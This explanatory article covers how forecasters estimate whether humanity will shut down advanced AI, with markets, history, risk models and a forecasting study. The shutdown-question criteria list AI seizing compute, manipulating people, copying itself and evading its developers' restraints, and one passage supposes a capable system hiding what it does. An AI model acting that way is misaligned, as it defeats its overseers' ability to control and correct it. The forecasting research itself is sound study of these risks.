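# Forecasting whether humanity will shut down or destroy advanced AI

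## What it means to shut down or destroy advanced AI

People who forecast the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether AI will end humanity, and also whether humanity will deliberately disable, ban or destroy AI. Both questions concern advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as today's best general models, including future ones that would outperform people at most tasks.

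The first question reached a wide public in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed it with a personal estimate that the odds of human extinction within a decade are above 10%. People disagree enormously about the odds, but they mostly agree that AI-caused extinction means AI is a proximate cause of humanity's end. Some forecasting questions use a world population below 5,000 as the test.

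There is no agreed definition of shutting down advanced AI. The phrase could cover a company deleting one misbehaving model, or governments signing a treaty and emptying every data centre on earth. A forecaster can consistently think the first nearly certain and the second nearly impossible. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists one betting market on an international moratorium by the end of 2033 and others on a military operation to slow AI development by 2030 or 2035. Each price applies only to the event its market specifies, so none of them gives the overall chance that humanity will shut down AI.

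### Five events, from one model to all of them

The core of an AI model is its weights, a file of numbers that training produces and that anyone who has the file can copy. Running the model takes compute, meaning chips and data centres. Making a new model also takes compute, along with knowledge of published methods and the experience of engineers. A shutdown can remove any of these and leave the others, and what remains largely determines how fast AI could come back.

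| Event | Who acts | What stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system shutdown | A developer, by choice or under orders | One of its own AI systems | Its other models, its chips and its staff; often a stored copy of the weights |
| Government restriction | A state | The release or use of one particular model, perhaps only in that country | The weights, in most cases, and everything else the developer owns |
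| National ban | One country | A broad class of AI research or development inside its borders | Foreign development, chips, know-how, and possibly models already in service |
| International moratorium | The main AI powers, by agreement | Development beyond some level, for a time or indefinitely | Models below that level, chips (perhaps under inspection), knowledge |
| Total dismantling | People worldwide, in practice mostly governments | The operation of all advanced AI | Knowledge, any hidden copies of weights, and chips unless people destroy those too |

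The rows are ordered by reach, which is not quite the same as severity, since a national ban can leave every existing model running while the shutdown of a single system may destroy it. An event can also happen without the ones above it. The main AI powers could agree to halt development without any of them having first passed a national ban, so a forecaster cannot assume that the probabilities fall from each row to the next.

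Taken literally, the top row also includes every routine retirement of an outdated model, so a forecasting question about single-system shutdowns has to specify a reason, such as dangerous behaviour. A government restriction can amount to a shutdown if a regulator orders a developer to switch a model off. It can also be much weaker, such as a three-month delay to a release, during which the developer may still use the model internally.

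In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise the bill for a national ban that they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks (or that someone could easily modify to do so), or as AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. On a broad reading, the first half of that definition might already cover models on sale today, so the agency would have working systems to destroy, but on a narrow reading the ban covers only AI that nobody has built yet.

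How much a ban must achieve to count also depends on the question's wording. *Will the United States ban AI research by the end of 2037?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, requires a ban on general capabilities research. A law against neural networks with over 100 billion parameters would count, but a law against AI for military drones would not. The question's creator also told traders that a federal ban would count even if it were widely acknowledged as ineffectual, so the question could resolve "yes" even if American laboratories continued the research. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* has stricter rules. It counts an international moratorium only if the moratorium appears to be working and has sharply curtailed development worldwide.

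Only total dismantling really resembles human extinction. Unlike extinction, though, it could be reversed as long as someone has a copy of the weights, or remembers how to make them and can get the chips.

### Endings nobody chose, and endings that may not last

AI development could also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. Researchers might hit a technical plateau, investors might pull out before data centres are finished, or armies might destroy chip factories and power stations for ordinary military reasons. None of these is a shutdown in the sense of the five events, because AI development would end only as a side effect. A strike on data centres meant to slow AI down would count, even if it did the same damage as an ordinary military attack.

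The Manifold market on survival to 2035 shows how easily a deliberate end to AI can be confused with an unintended one. Its creator assumes that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default, and asks traders to pick the reason why humanity is still alive. The options include a moratorium and "AI winter", in which progress runs into technical or economic limits. A nuclear war that indirectly halts AI falls under "other". In one snapshot traders gave the moratorium 17% and AI winter 33%. The creator later ruled that AI winter also wins if superintelligence has not arrived by 2035 and no significant political restraint exists, so the 33% includes worlds in which AI is still advancing briskly. The two figures therefore don't show that traders thought AI was about twice as likely to stall as to be stopped by people.

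Motives will often be mixed. Investors may pull out partly because they expect a ban, and a government may ration electricity to data centres to keep household bills down but also welcome the resulting slowdown in AI. A workable test is whether stopping AI was among the aims of the people who acted.

Duration is separate from intent. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and impose a temporary pause on a wider class of systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally defines this class as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Models already released would apparently stay in service.

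The pause in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill has no end date. It would lift once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Congress could prolong the temporary pause for years by declining to fund the department, and a later Congress could repeal the permanent approval requirement. The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and neither chamber's version has become law. Since no law can guarantee permanence, a careful forecasting question gives a date, and the forecaster estimates whether the halt will still be in force on that date.

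### How forecasters put numbers on such events

A probability forecast attaches a percentage to an event. For example, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question titled *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. At one point, with 44 forecasters, the median answer was 1%, but a minority gave high probabilities, which raised the mean to 19.1%. Judging whether a forecaster's 1% forecasts are good takes a long series of outcomes rather than a single one, because about one in a hundred of those events should happen.

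In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays one dollar sells for 14 cents, the price implies a probability of 14%. In mid-2026, the implied probability was roughly 14% in "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100", a Manifold market by the user James Dillard in which 814 traders bet play money.

Other groups select their forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters on subjects such as AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk (Forecasting Research Institute, *About FRI*). Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a study in which the institute worked with 21 AI experts and a group of superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions.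 That record has some value, but nobody has a proven record on questions about the year 2100.

Every such question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it resolves as yes or no. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* comes from the institute's study and is about developers who disable or destroy their own system after it seeks power. For a yes, the system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, and an attempt to disable it is enough.

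A conditional forecast is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. On Manifold, in a market with very little trading, the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 45% if a shutdown of that kind happens before 2050 and 13% if none does. A system alarming enough to shut down is already a sign of higher risk, so the gap between these figures need not mean that shutting AI down is dangerous.

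### Butler, Herbert and the destruction of machines

The idea that people might destroy machines before the machines overtook them is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. He applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to steam engines and watches. Butler argued that machines develop far faster than animals, and that people keep giving them more power to regulate themselves, which will do for machines what intellect has done for humanity. He concluded that people are making their own successors.

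Butler expected the machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, rather than wipe them out. He thought they would treat people kindly because they would need human hands to feed and repair them. In the letter, he still calls for "war to the death" against every machine, with no exceptions. To anyone who finds this impractical, he replies that if people can no longer destroy the machines, their servitude has already begun. By the same reasoning, people would be servants of farming, since they could not give that up either. Still, Butler had noticed that a shutdown gets harder the more people depend on what they would shut down.

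Butler later expanded the letter into several chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and he recalls in a preface that the book began with it. The narrator visits a country that wrecked its machines some five hundred years earlier, after a learned treatise convinced people that they were dangerous. The treatise concedes that humanity would die out in six weeks without any machines, and proposes destroying only the inventions of the last 300 years. After several years of wrangling, the parties agree on 271 years, which is just long enough to ban a mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil war reportedly halves the population, and the anti-machine party fights it with every existing military improvement and several new ones. The victors burn the engineering books and workshops, but they miss enough that centuries later antiquarians can fill museums with fragments and work out what each machine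 did. By then nobody wants to use them. The story is satire, but it also sketches reasonably well a dismantling with an arbitrary threshold, ruinous losses and knowledge that outlives the ban.

Alan Turing cited the novel around 1951, when he wrote that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on AI and human survival, describes Butler's letter and *Frankenstein* as early expressions of the fear that human creations will turn on their makers.

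The phrase "Butlerian Jihad" comes from Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965). It refers to a revolt, long before the story begins, that destroyed all computers and thinking machines across many planets and left behind a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." In the fiction, the name honours the revolt's instigator, Jehanne Butler, though Dune Wiki's *The Butlerian Jihad* treats an allusion to Samuel Butler as likely. In a passage that Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book* (2026) reprints, the movement dwindles as it runs out of machines to destroy, but the hatred of them lasts. The rebels opposed both the machines people had come to depend on and the class of technocrats who had come to rule through them. As Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* points out, no robots were trying to exterminate humanity. A forecaster who expects a shutdown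 only once the public fears extinction would have missed both this revolt, whose rebels feared other people, and Samuel Butler's machine-breakers, who feared domestication.

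## Why the two questions are asked together

Humanity could survive advanced AI without ever shutting it down, although extinction and shutdown can sound like the only ways a contest could end. In 2100 people could still be running advanced AI in ordinary data centres. A forecaster who puts AI-caused extinction at 10% therefore doesn't have to put shutdown at 90%.

A shutdown and human extinction could also both happen, as long as the shutdown comes first. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but don't prevent it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a global halt that humanity could lift once it had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. If that confidence turned out to be wrong, extinction could follow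 the halt. The shutdown attempt that settles Manifold's question about power-seeking AI could also fail, and the system could go on to wipe out humanity.

### What the second question adds

A forecaster who answers only the extinction question doesn't say how likely each of the other outcomes is. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) uses five scenarios from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to cover the whole range. In early 2025, its 220 forecasters gave 18.1% to "Paperclipalypse", in which AI destroys humanity, and 12% to "AI-Fizzle", in which progress disappoints. The other 70% or so went to three worlds in which AI continues, two of them pleasant. None of the five is a deliberate halt, so anyone who expects a moratorium has to count it under one of them, probably AI-Fizzle.

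Asking about shutdown also shows how much human resistance a forecaster has already allowed for. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of what happens if AI progress continues unchecked, in which, according to Semafor, humanity does not survive. If someone does check that progress, the scenario does not forecast what will actually happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares two groups that disagree about the danger. Their disagreement comes mainly from different expectations about how soon AI will far outstrip people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how adequately society will respond. Two people may therefore differ only about how governments will respond, and their extinction forecasts alone would not show this.

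Some questions exclude part of the human response by what they assume. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a Metaculus question about a world that has already built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In October 2025 the forecast was 2%, from 142 forecasters. The forecast for Metaculus' question about AI-caused extinction before 2100 was also 2%, from 76 forecasters, but that question includes futures in which people stop AI before it becomes AGI.

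The two questions are also asked together because forecasters can observe a shutdown, whereas nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* study helped generate 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views about AI risk. The researchers then estimated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast of extinction. Experts found the question of whether a power-seeking AI would be shut down before 2050 among the most informative. The institute therefore asks on Metaculus about extinction, about four nearer-term indicators including that shutdown, and about extinction given each indicator.

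*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute paired the subjects again. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The survey also covered the chance that a major government restricts the release of an AI model. If a forecaster does badly on government restrictions over the next few years, that is some reason to distrust their view of how governments would behave in a crisis, but a much weaker reason to distrust their view of AI itself.

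The questions in these pairs are not exact opposites. The reverse of James Dillard's market on AI wiping out humanity would be a market on whether humanity will wipe out AI before 2100. Kendiukhov's closest markets to that are the ones on a moratorium and on military action, which could both resolve "yes" with plenty of AI still running. On Metaculus, 12 forecasters in October 2024 gave 70% to the shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050, compared with the 2% for extinction by 2100. The 35-fold difference doesn't measure humanity's chances against AI, because the shutdown question requires an attempt to switch off a single system, while the extinction question requires the near-total loss of a species.

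### One number, several beliefs

An extinction forecast is a weighted average of two others:

P(extinction) = P(stop) × P(extinction given stop) + P(no stop) × P(extinction given no stop)

"Stop" can stand for any kind of shutdown, as long as it means the same thing in every term. The formula is just arithmetic and holds for anyone whose beliefs are consistent, but very different beliefs can produce the same total. The numbers in this table are invented.

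| | Someone who trusts governments | Someone who trusts the technology |
|---|---|---|
| P(stop) | 80% | 20% |
| P(extinction given stop) | 2.5% | 30% |
| P(extinction given no stop) | 40% | 5% |
| P(extinction) | 10% | 10% |

The person who trusts governments and the person who trusts the technology both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The first thinks unchecked AI is very dangerous but expects people to check it in time. The second expects AI to go well unless something alarming happens, and thinks people would stop it only in that case, perhaps too late. If they learned that AI would never be stopped, the first would raise the estimate to 40% and the second would lower it to 5%.

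Most public estimates of extinction risk don't include these parts. Axios reports estimates of over 10% from Hubinger, 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. As reported, none of the three includes a probability that people will stop AI, so a reader can't tell which column of the table each estimate resembles.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has come closer to estimating every term in the formula. 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is about "Plan A", the verified US–China slowdown in *AI 2040*. Plan A's writers think there is a 5–20% chance that something like it happens. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does, and thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not if the current race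 continues.

If "more likely than not" means exactly 50%, and the race continues unless Plan A happens, the overall chance of disaster is about 48% when Plan A has a 5% chance and 43% when it has a 20% chance. Raising the chance of the slowdown from 5% to 20% removes only about five points because the slowdown remains unlikely. Making it certain would bring the total down to 15%. These are rough estimates, since losing control of AI might not lead to extinction, and Plan A and a race are not the only possibilities.

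The formula can also reveal inconsistent forecasts, because the total has to lie between the two conditional figures. Traders on Manifold put the risk of extinction at 45% with the shutdown of a power-seeking AI and 13% without it. The forecast probability of the shutdown was 66%, which implies an overall extinction risk of about 34%. Dillard's market put the overall risk at 14%, which, with those conditional figures, would require a shutdown probability of only about 3%. The wordings and dates differ and trading was thin, so the discrepancy is only weak evidence of inconsistency.

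### Which comes first

Splitting the forecast in two still leaves out timing. Extinction and permanent shutdown are competing risks, so whichever happens first prevents the other. The usual way to model them is with hazard rates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, defines the hazard as the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year, rather than 12%, because each month's 1% applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

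Let extinction have a constant rate of *d* a year and permanent shutdown a constant rate of *s* a year, and let neither rate depend on the other. The chance that neither event has happened by time *t* is exp(−(*d* + *s*)*t*). In a very short interval of length *h* after that, the chance of extinction is *d* × *h*, provided the world has got that far. So the chance that extinction comes first, and comes in that interval, is *d* × *h* × exp(−(*d* + *s*)*t*). Adding up all the intervals from now until year *T* gives:

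P(extinction within *T* years) = *d*/(*d* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*d* + *s*)*T*))

The part in the outer brackets is the chance that either event happens within *T* years. The fraction in front is extinction's share of that chance. For shutdown, the fraction becomes *s*/(*d* + *s*) and everything else stays the same.

If *d* = 1%, *s* = 2% and *T* = 25 years, the chance of extinction within 25 years is 17.6%, the chance of shutdown is 35.2%, and the chance of neither is 47.2%. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. If shutdown were impossible, the chance of extinction would be 22.1%.

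The possibility of shutdown therefore lowers the probability of extinction by only 4.5 percentage points, even though a shutdown happens in more than a third of these futures, because in most of those humanity would have lasted the 25 years anyway. The benefit grows over longer periods. If the yearly danger is constant and shutdown is impossible, extinction eventually becomes practically certain, whereas with these two rates its probability never exceeds one in three.

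"Extinction given no stop" can refer to two different probabilities. In this example, 27.1% of the futures that contain no shutdown end in extinction, compared with 22.1% in a world where shutdown is impossible. The first figure is higher because if humanity goes extinct in year three, there is no time left for a shutdown, so that future always counts as no-stop, while many futures that would have survived leave the no-stop group when people shut AI down. The decomposition uses the 27.1%. A forecaster who wants to know how much difference a shutdown makes should use the 22.1%, so anyone who puts the question to a panel needs to say which they mean.

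*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same method to divide the blame for a catastrophe between two countries developing AI. In a simulated race, the leading country causes a catastrophe first in 67% of cases and its follower in 13%, which add up to the total risk of 80%. The risks that each country would pose by itself cannot be added this way, because some catastrophes would be counted twice. Adding separate forecasts of extinction and shutdown leads to the same mistake.

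### Rates that change, and stops that end

Constant hazard rates are convenient but not very believable. In Gan's models, the hazard rises with an AI's capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total hazard in an 18-month burst of development comes in the last three months.

Timing matters even when the total danger stays the same. In the 25-year example, suppose the danger is 2.5% a year for ten years and zero for the other fifteen, and the chance of shutdown is still 2% a year. If the ten dangerous years come first, the chance of extinction is 20.1%. If they come last, it is 14.9%, because people have had fifteen years to shut AI down. A shutdown rate that is low now and rises only once the danger is obvious would lower the chance of extinction less than its average suggests.

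The two rates are also unlikely to be independent, because the same incident might both reveal a danger and frighten people into acting. In a simple example, AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 2% yearly risk of extinction, or harmless, with no risk. Without any shutdown, the chance of extinction within 25 years is 19.7%. If people shut down dangerous AI at a rate of 4% a year and leave harmless AI alone, this falls to 12.9%. If they do the opposite, it stays at 19.7%, because they shut down only harmless AI. The average shutdown rate is 2% a year in both cases. The second case could happen because a clumsy, harmless system may look more alarming than a capable one that hides what it is doing.

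The assumption that shutdowns are permanent is probably the least realistic. If they instead last ten years on average, and AI is just as dangerous afterwards, the 25-year chance of extinction at the original rates rises from 17.6% to 19.8%. That removes about half the benefit of shutdown.

People disagree about whether AI would be as dangerous after a temporary stop. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a deal collapsed after years of chip production, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A therefore includes ways to destroy the data centres built since the deal. But safety research can continue during a pause. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% in a race to 2.3% if both countries pause for 36 months. Those figures come from an illustrative scenario in which both countries comply, and they depend heavily on how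 quickly safety research produces results. Still, they show that a temporary stop could in principle remove most of the risk that a permanent one would.

### Warnings that undo themselves

Forecasters are trying to predict the behaviour of people who can read their forecasts. A credible warning of extinction might lead those people to shut AI down and so prevent the extinction, as the forecaster presumably hoped.

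Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think rapid development of smarter-than-human AI would most likely kill everyone, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online resources, they explain that they mean the title as a warning, like one given to a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, and not as a statement of complete certainty. Nobody would call that warning a bad forecast if the friend put the vial down.

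The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, now campaigns for the slowdown in Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027* reached millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance. Nobody knows whether it made a slowdown more or less likely, or by how much. A story about AI powerful enough to take over the world might persuade one government to stop development and another to try to build such AI first.

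In the competing-risks model, a self-defeating forecast raises *s*, the yearly shutdown rate. Suppose, again for illustration, that extinction has a rate of 1% a year and that *s* is always one fifth of the 25-year extinction risk that forecasters publish. They first publish 22.1%, the risk without any shutdown. The public becomes alarmed, the shutdown rate rises to 4.4%, and the true risk falls to 13.7%. If the forecasters then publish 13.7%, people relax and the true risk rises to 16.2%. Only a forecast of about 15.6% would remain correct after everybody had read it. Real forecasters don't know how the public would respond, so they can't calculate this number, but they can say whether their forecast allows for a response.

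A separate forecast for a world that takes no action avoids some of this trouble. It could still be correct if people shut AI down, though nobody could then check it. A forecast of shutdown can also make shutdown less likely. If enough people are confident that governments will step in, they may not press governments to act.

In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains of a simpler confusion: critics treat "there is a risk that X happens" as if it meant "X will happen". He compares the warning to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

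### Häggström's three routes to survival

Häggström also offers a useful way of placing shutdown among the alternatives. If humanity survives, he thinks it will mostly be by one of three routes:

- a technical obstacle stops progress before AI can overpower people;
- alignment, the problem of giving powerful AI goals compatible with human welfare, turns out to be much easier than expected, or solves itself;
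- people enforce a moratorium, either indefinitely or until developers can guarantee that it is safe to go on.

Only the moratorium counts as a "stop" in the decomposition. A technical obstacle or easy alignment would lower the risk of extinction without a stop. Easy alignment would keep the yearly rate *d* low from the beginning, whereas a technical obstacle might lower it only after some dangerous years.

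The routes overlap, as Häggström admits. An obstacle might delay superintelligence until 2070 and give researchers time to solve a moderately hard alignment problem. Companies might give up when they face both a technical difficulty and burdensome regulation, though they could have overcome either alone. A pandemic could also end civilisation before AI does, which would avoid an AI apocalypse but would hardly help humanity survive.

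Häggström uses the scheme to challenge people who oppose a moratorium. He thinks they must be relying heavily on a technical obstacle or easy alignment, and should say how much and why. The request is fair, but his inference is too hasty, because someone might doubt both and still oppose a moratorium if they expect governments to abuse it or secret projects to continue regardless. Häggström does mention opponents who think a moratorium is impossible, and dismisses them as fatalists. But a person who thinks a moratorium is possible but would barely reduce the risk isn't a fatalist. They assign a high probability to extinction even with a moratorium.

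Manifold's market on why humanity is still alive in 2035 follows nearly the same scheme. In July 2025, traders gave 42% to an AI winter, 30% to benign superintelligence, 15% to an effective moratorium and 13% to something else. By September, AI winter had fallen nine points, "something else" had risen ten, and the moratorium had barely moved. Fewer than thirty people had traded, so a couple of them could have caused the whole change.

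"Benign superintelligence" is also a broader category than easy alignment. The market's creator told traders on Manifold that it would include a malign superintelligence that killed many people, as long as the species survived. One trader called this "an incredibly low bar" and bought in. The market is void if humanity is extinct, so all its percentages are conditional on human survival. A forecaster who gives humanity a 70% chance of reaching 2035 and accepts the September price of 17% for a moratorium should put the overall chance that a moratorium saves humanity at about 12%.

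## A shutdown as a warning sign

When forecasters imagine an AI company shutting down one of its own systems for seeking power, they become, on average, more worried about human extinction. The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked two groups how likely such a shutdown was and how it would change their forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Tegan McCaslin and eight colleagues published the results in *Conditional Trees* in August 2024. They were mainly testing a way of writing informative questions rather than studying shutdowns.

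### From interviews to forecasts

The researchers first interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. An interviewee gave a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then named an event that would change that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030. The interviewer then asked for further events at later dates. The answers form a tree that splits on whether each event happens, and each branch ends in a revised probability of extinction.

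The institute's staff turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a shortlist of thirteen, two of them popular questions from Metaculus. In the main survey, in July 2023, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts took a shorter version with three or six questions picked at random, so only four to six experts answered each question, and five answered the one about a shutdown.

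Respondents estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. These answers and their overall extinction forecast determine the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen. Respondents often gave impossible combinations at first, in which the event followed by extinction was more likely than extinction overall. The survey software then prompted them to revise their answers.

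All eight superforecasters had put the probability of extinction below 1%. The experts had all put it above 1%, and all but one at 5% or more. The experts were recruited largely through the study's funder and the effective altruism community, which has long worried about AI. If the groups disagree, nobody can tell from this design whether the cause is forecasting skill, professional knowledge or prior opinion. Unfamiliarity with the arguments is a less likely explanation, because the superforecasters had recently taken part in the institute's long debate with worried experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic in that project spent 80 hours on it.

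### What counts as a shutdown

The question about developers who try to disable or destroy their own power-seeking system has the label ZA50. For a yes by 2050, the system must first have done at least one of these things autonomously:

- requisitioned a large amount of compute;
- opened or taken control of a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- tried to manipulate people into acting on its behalf;
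- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a factory;
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons;
- taken steps to spread itself, or to get round its developers' or users' attempts to restrain it;
- engaged in hacking or cyberattacks.

The developers may act voluntarily or because a regulator forces them. An attempt is enough, so the answer is still yes if an AI copies itself to another continent and its developers wipe only the original. The minimum development cost of $5 million also excludes little. For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that cost an estimated $35 million to train in 2017.

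The wording does not define "disable". Developers who catch a model misbehaving in a test and retrain it have arguably disabled it, and if that counts, the event could become routine. On a stricter reading, they would have to switch the system off for good. The question's title on Manifold refers to a shutdown "due to" the behaviour, but the criteria require only that the shutdown come afterwards. The question could therefore resolve yes if a company retired an old model for being slow and that model had once hacked something.

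### Bad news for both groups

The table gives the two groups' answers to ZA50. Relative risk is the probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by the person's overall probability of extinction. The last row is the product of the averages, so it is only a rough guide to what anyone believed.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered ZA50 | 8 | 5 |
| Group's average forecast of extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 17% |
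| Probability of a shutdown attempt by 2050 | 38% | 54% |
| Relative risk if it happens | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Implied forecast of extinction if it happens | 0.6% | 24% |

If 2050 arrives without a shutdown attempt, the experts' risk estimate falls to about 0.6 times its starting level, or roughly 10%, because they think an attempt is more likely than not. An attempt would surprise the superforecasters more. In the institute's earlier debate, sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, which fits the superforecasters' larger relative risk here.

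The two groups would still disagree after a shutdown. The experts' forecast is almost 70 times the superforecasters' before a shutdown and would still be about 40 times as high after one. In percentage points, the gap would grow.

The public forecasts of a shutdown attempt are well above both survey averages from July 2023. The Metaculus forecast was 70% in October 2024, and the Manifold forecast was 66% in May 2025, when eight people had traded. AI had advanced since the surveys, but the forecasters were also different people, so nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to events. Manifold's question also requires credible sources to report the attempt, which should make a yes slightly less likely. Both forecasts predate the AI incidents of 2026.

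The public evidence on what a shutdown would imply about the risk of extinction is much weaker. The prices of 45% for extinction with a shutdown and 13% without one come from Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100*, where only two people had traded by May 2026. The same market priced extinction at 13% if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, doubles every two years between 2023 and 2030, and at 5% if it doesn't. The overall probability of extinction must lie between 13% and 45% to fit the shutdown prices, and between 5% and 13% to fit the revenue prices. Only 13% satisfies both, and only if a shutdown is impossible and the revenue growth is certain, so these prices are better treated as two people's rough guesses.

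### What the answer is worth

An event can be terrifying and still make a poor forecasting question, because it will almost certainly never happen. Value of information allows for this by weighing each possible change of mind by its probability. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability *p*, the entropy is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

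It is zero when someone is certain and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a probability of *p*, and a shutdown a probability of *q*. The extinction forecast will become *p*₁ if the shutdown happens and *p*₀ if it doesn't. In the notation of Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, with the superscripts simplified, the value of information is the expected fall in entropy:

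VOI = H(*p*) − *q* H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) H(*p*₀)

McCaslin and colleagues get the same quantity from Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Take an imaginary person who holds the experts' average views, so that *p* is 17% and *q* is 54%. A relative risk of 1.4 makes *p*₁ 23.8%. The two possible forecasts have to average out at 17%, so *p*₀ must be 9.0%. (The published figure is nearer 10% because the researchers averaged different people's ratios.) The three entropies are 0.658, 0.792 and 0.437 bits, which gives:

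0.658 − 0.54 × 0.792 − 0.46 × 0.437 = 0.029 bits

A shutdown would make this person less certain, since 23.8% is closer to 50% than 17% is. All the gain in certainty comes from the possibility that no shutdown happens.

Someone who starts out almost certain that AI won't cause extinction has very little entropy to lose, so the researchers compare people fairly by dividing each score by its maximum, H(*p*). This maximum is what a forecaster would gain from learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. For the imaginary expert, 0.029 divided by 0.658 is 4.4%.

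The real experts averaged 3.0% of the maximum on ZA50 and the superforecasters 1.59%. The researchers scored each person separately and then averaged the scores. A single person who gave the superforecasters' average answers would have scored much higher, about 9%. An event with a 50% chance can at most double the risk, so no one can consistently believe both that an event is likely and that it would multiply the risk many times over. Averaging can combine one person's high probability with another's high multiplier, so the 38% probability and the 2.4 multiplier may not describe any one superforecaster's views.

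Seven of the superforecasters also assessed a popular Metaculus question about whether the United States would limit compute before 2050. The question scored 0.13% of the maximum, about a twelfth of the score for ZA50. Any legal limit on the amount of hardware or computing capacity available to a person, company or project would count, even one passed by a single town. Such a limit might be too weak to affect the risk of extinction, or have nothing to do with fear of AI, so it isn't surprising that the forecasters expected to learn little from it.

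The difference between those two scores could also be due to chance. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular ones from forecasting sites, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, which include ZA50 and the compute question, the interview questions scored eleven times as high, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). Within the main survey, no pair of questions in either group differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

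A single respondent could change a group's result substantially. The superforecasters' top-scoring question for 2030 was about AI systems that lock large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person scored 25% of the maximum, which raised the group's average to 3.55%. In the quick round two months earlier, the same person had scored 1.8% on the same question.

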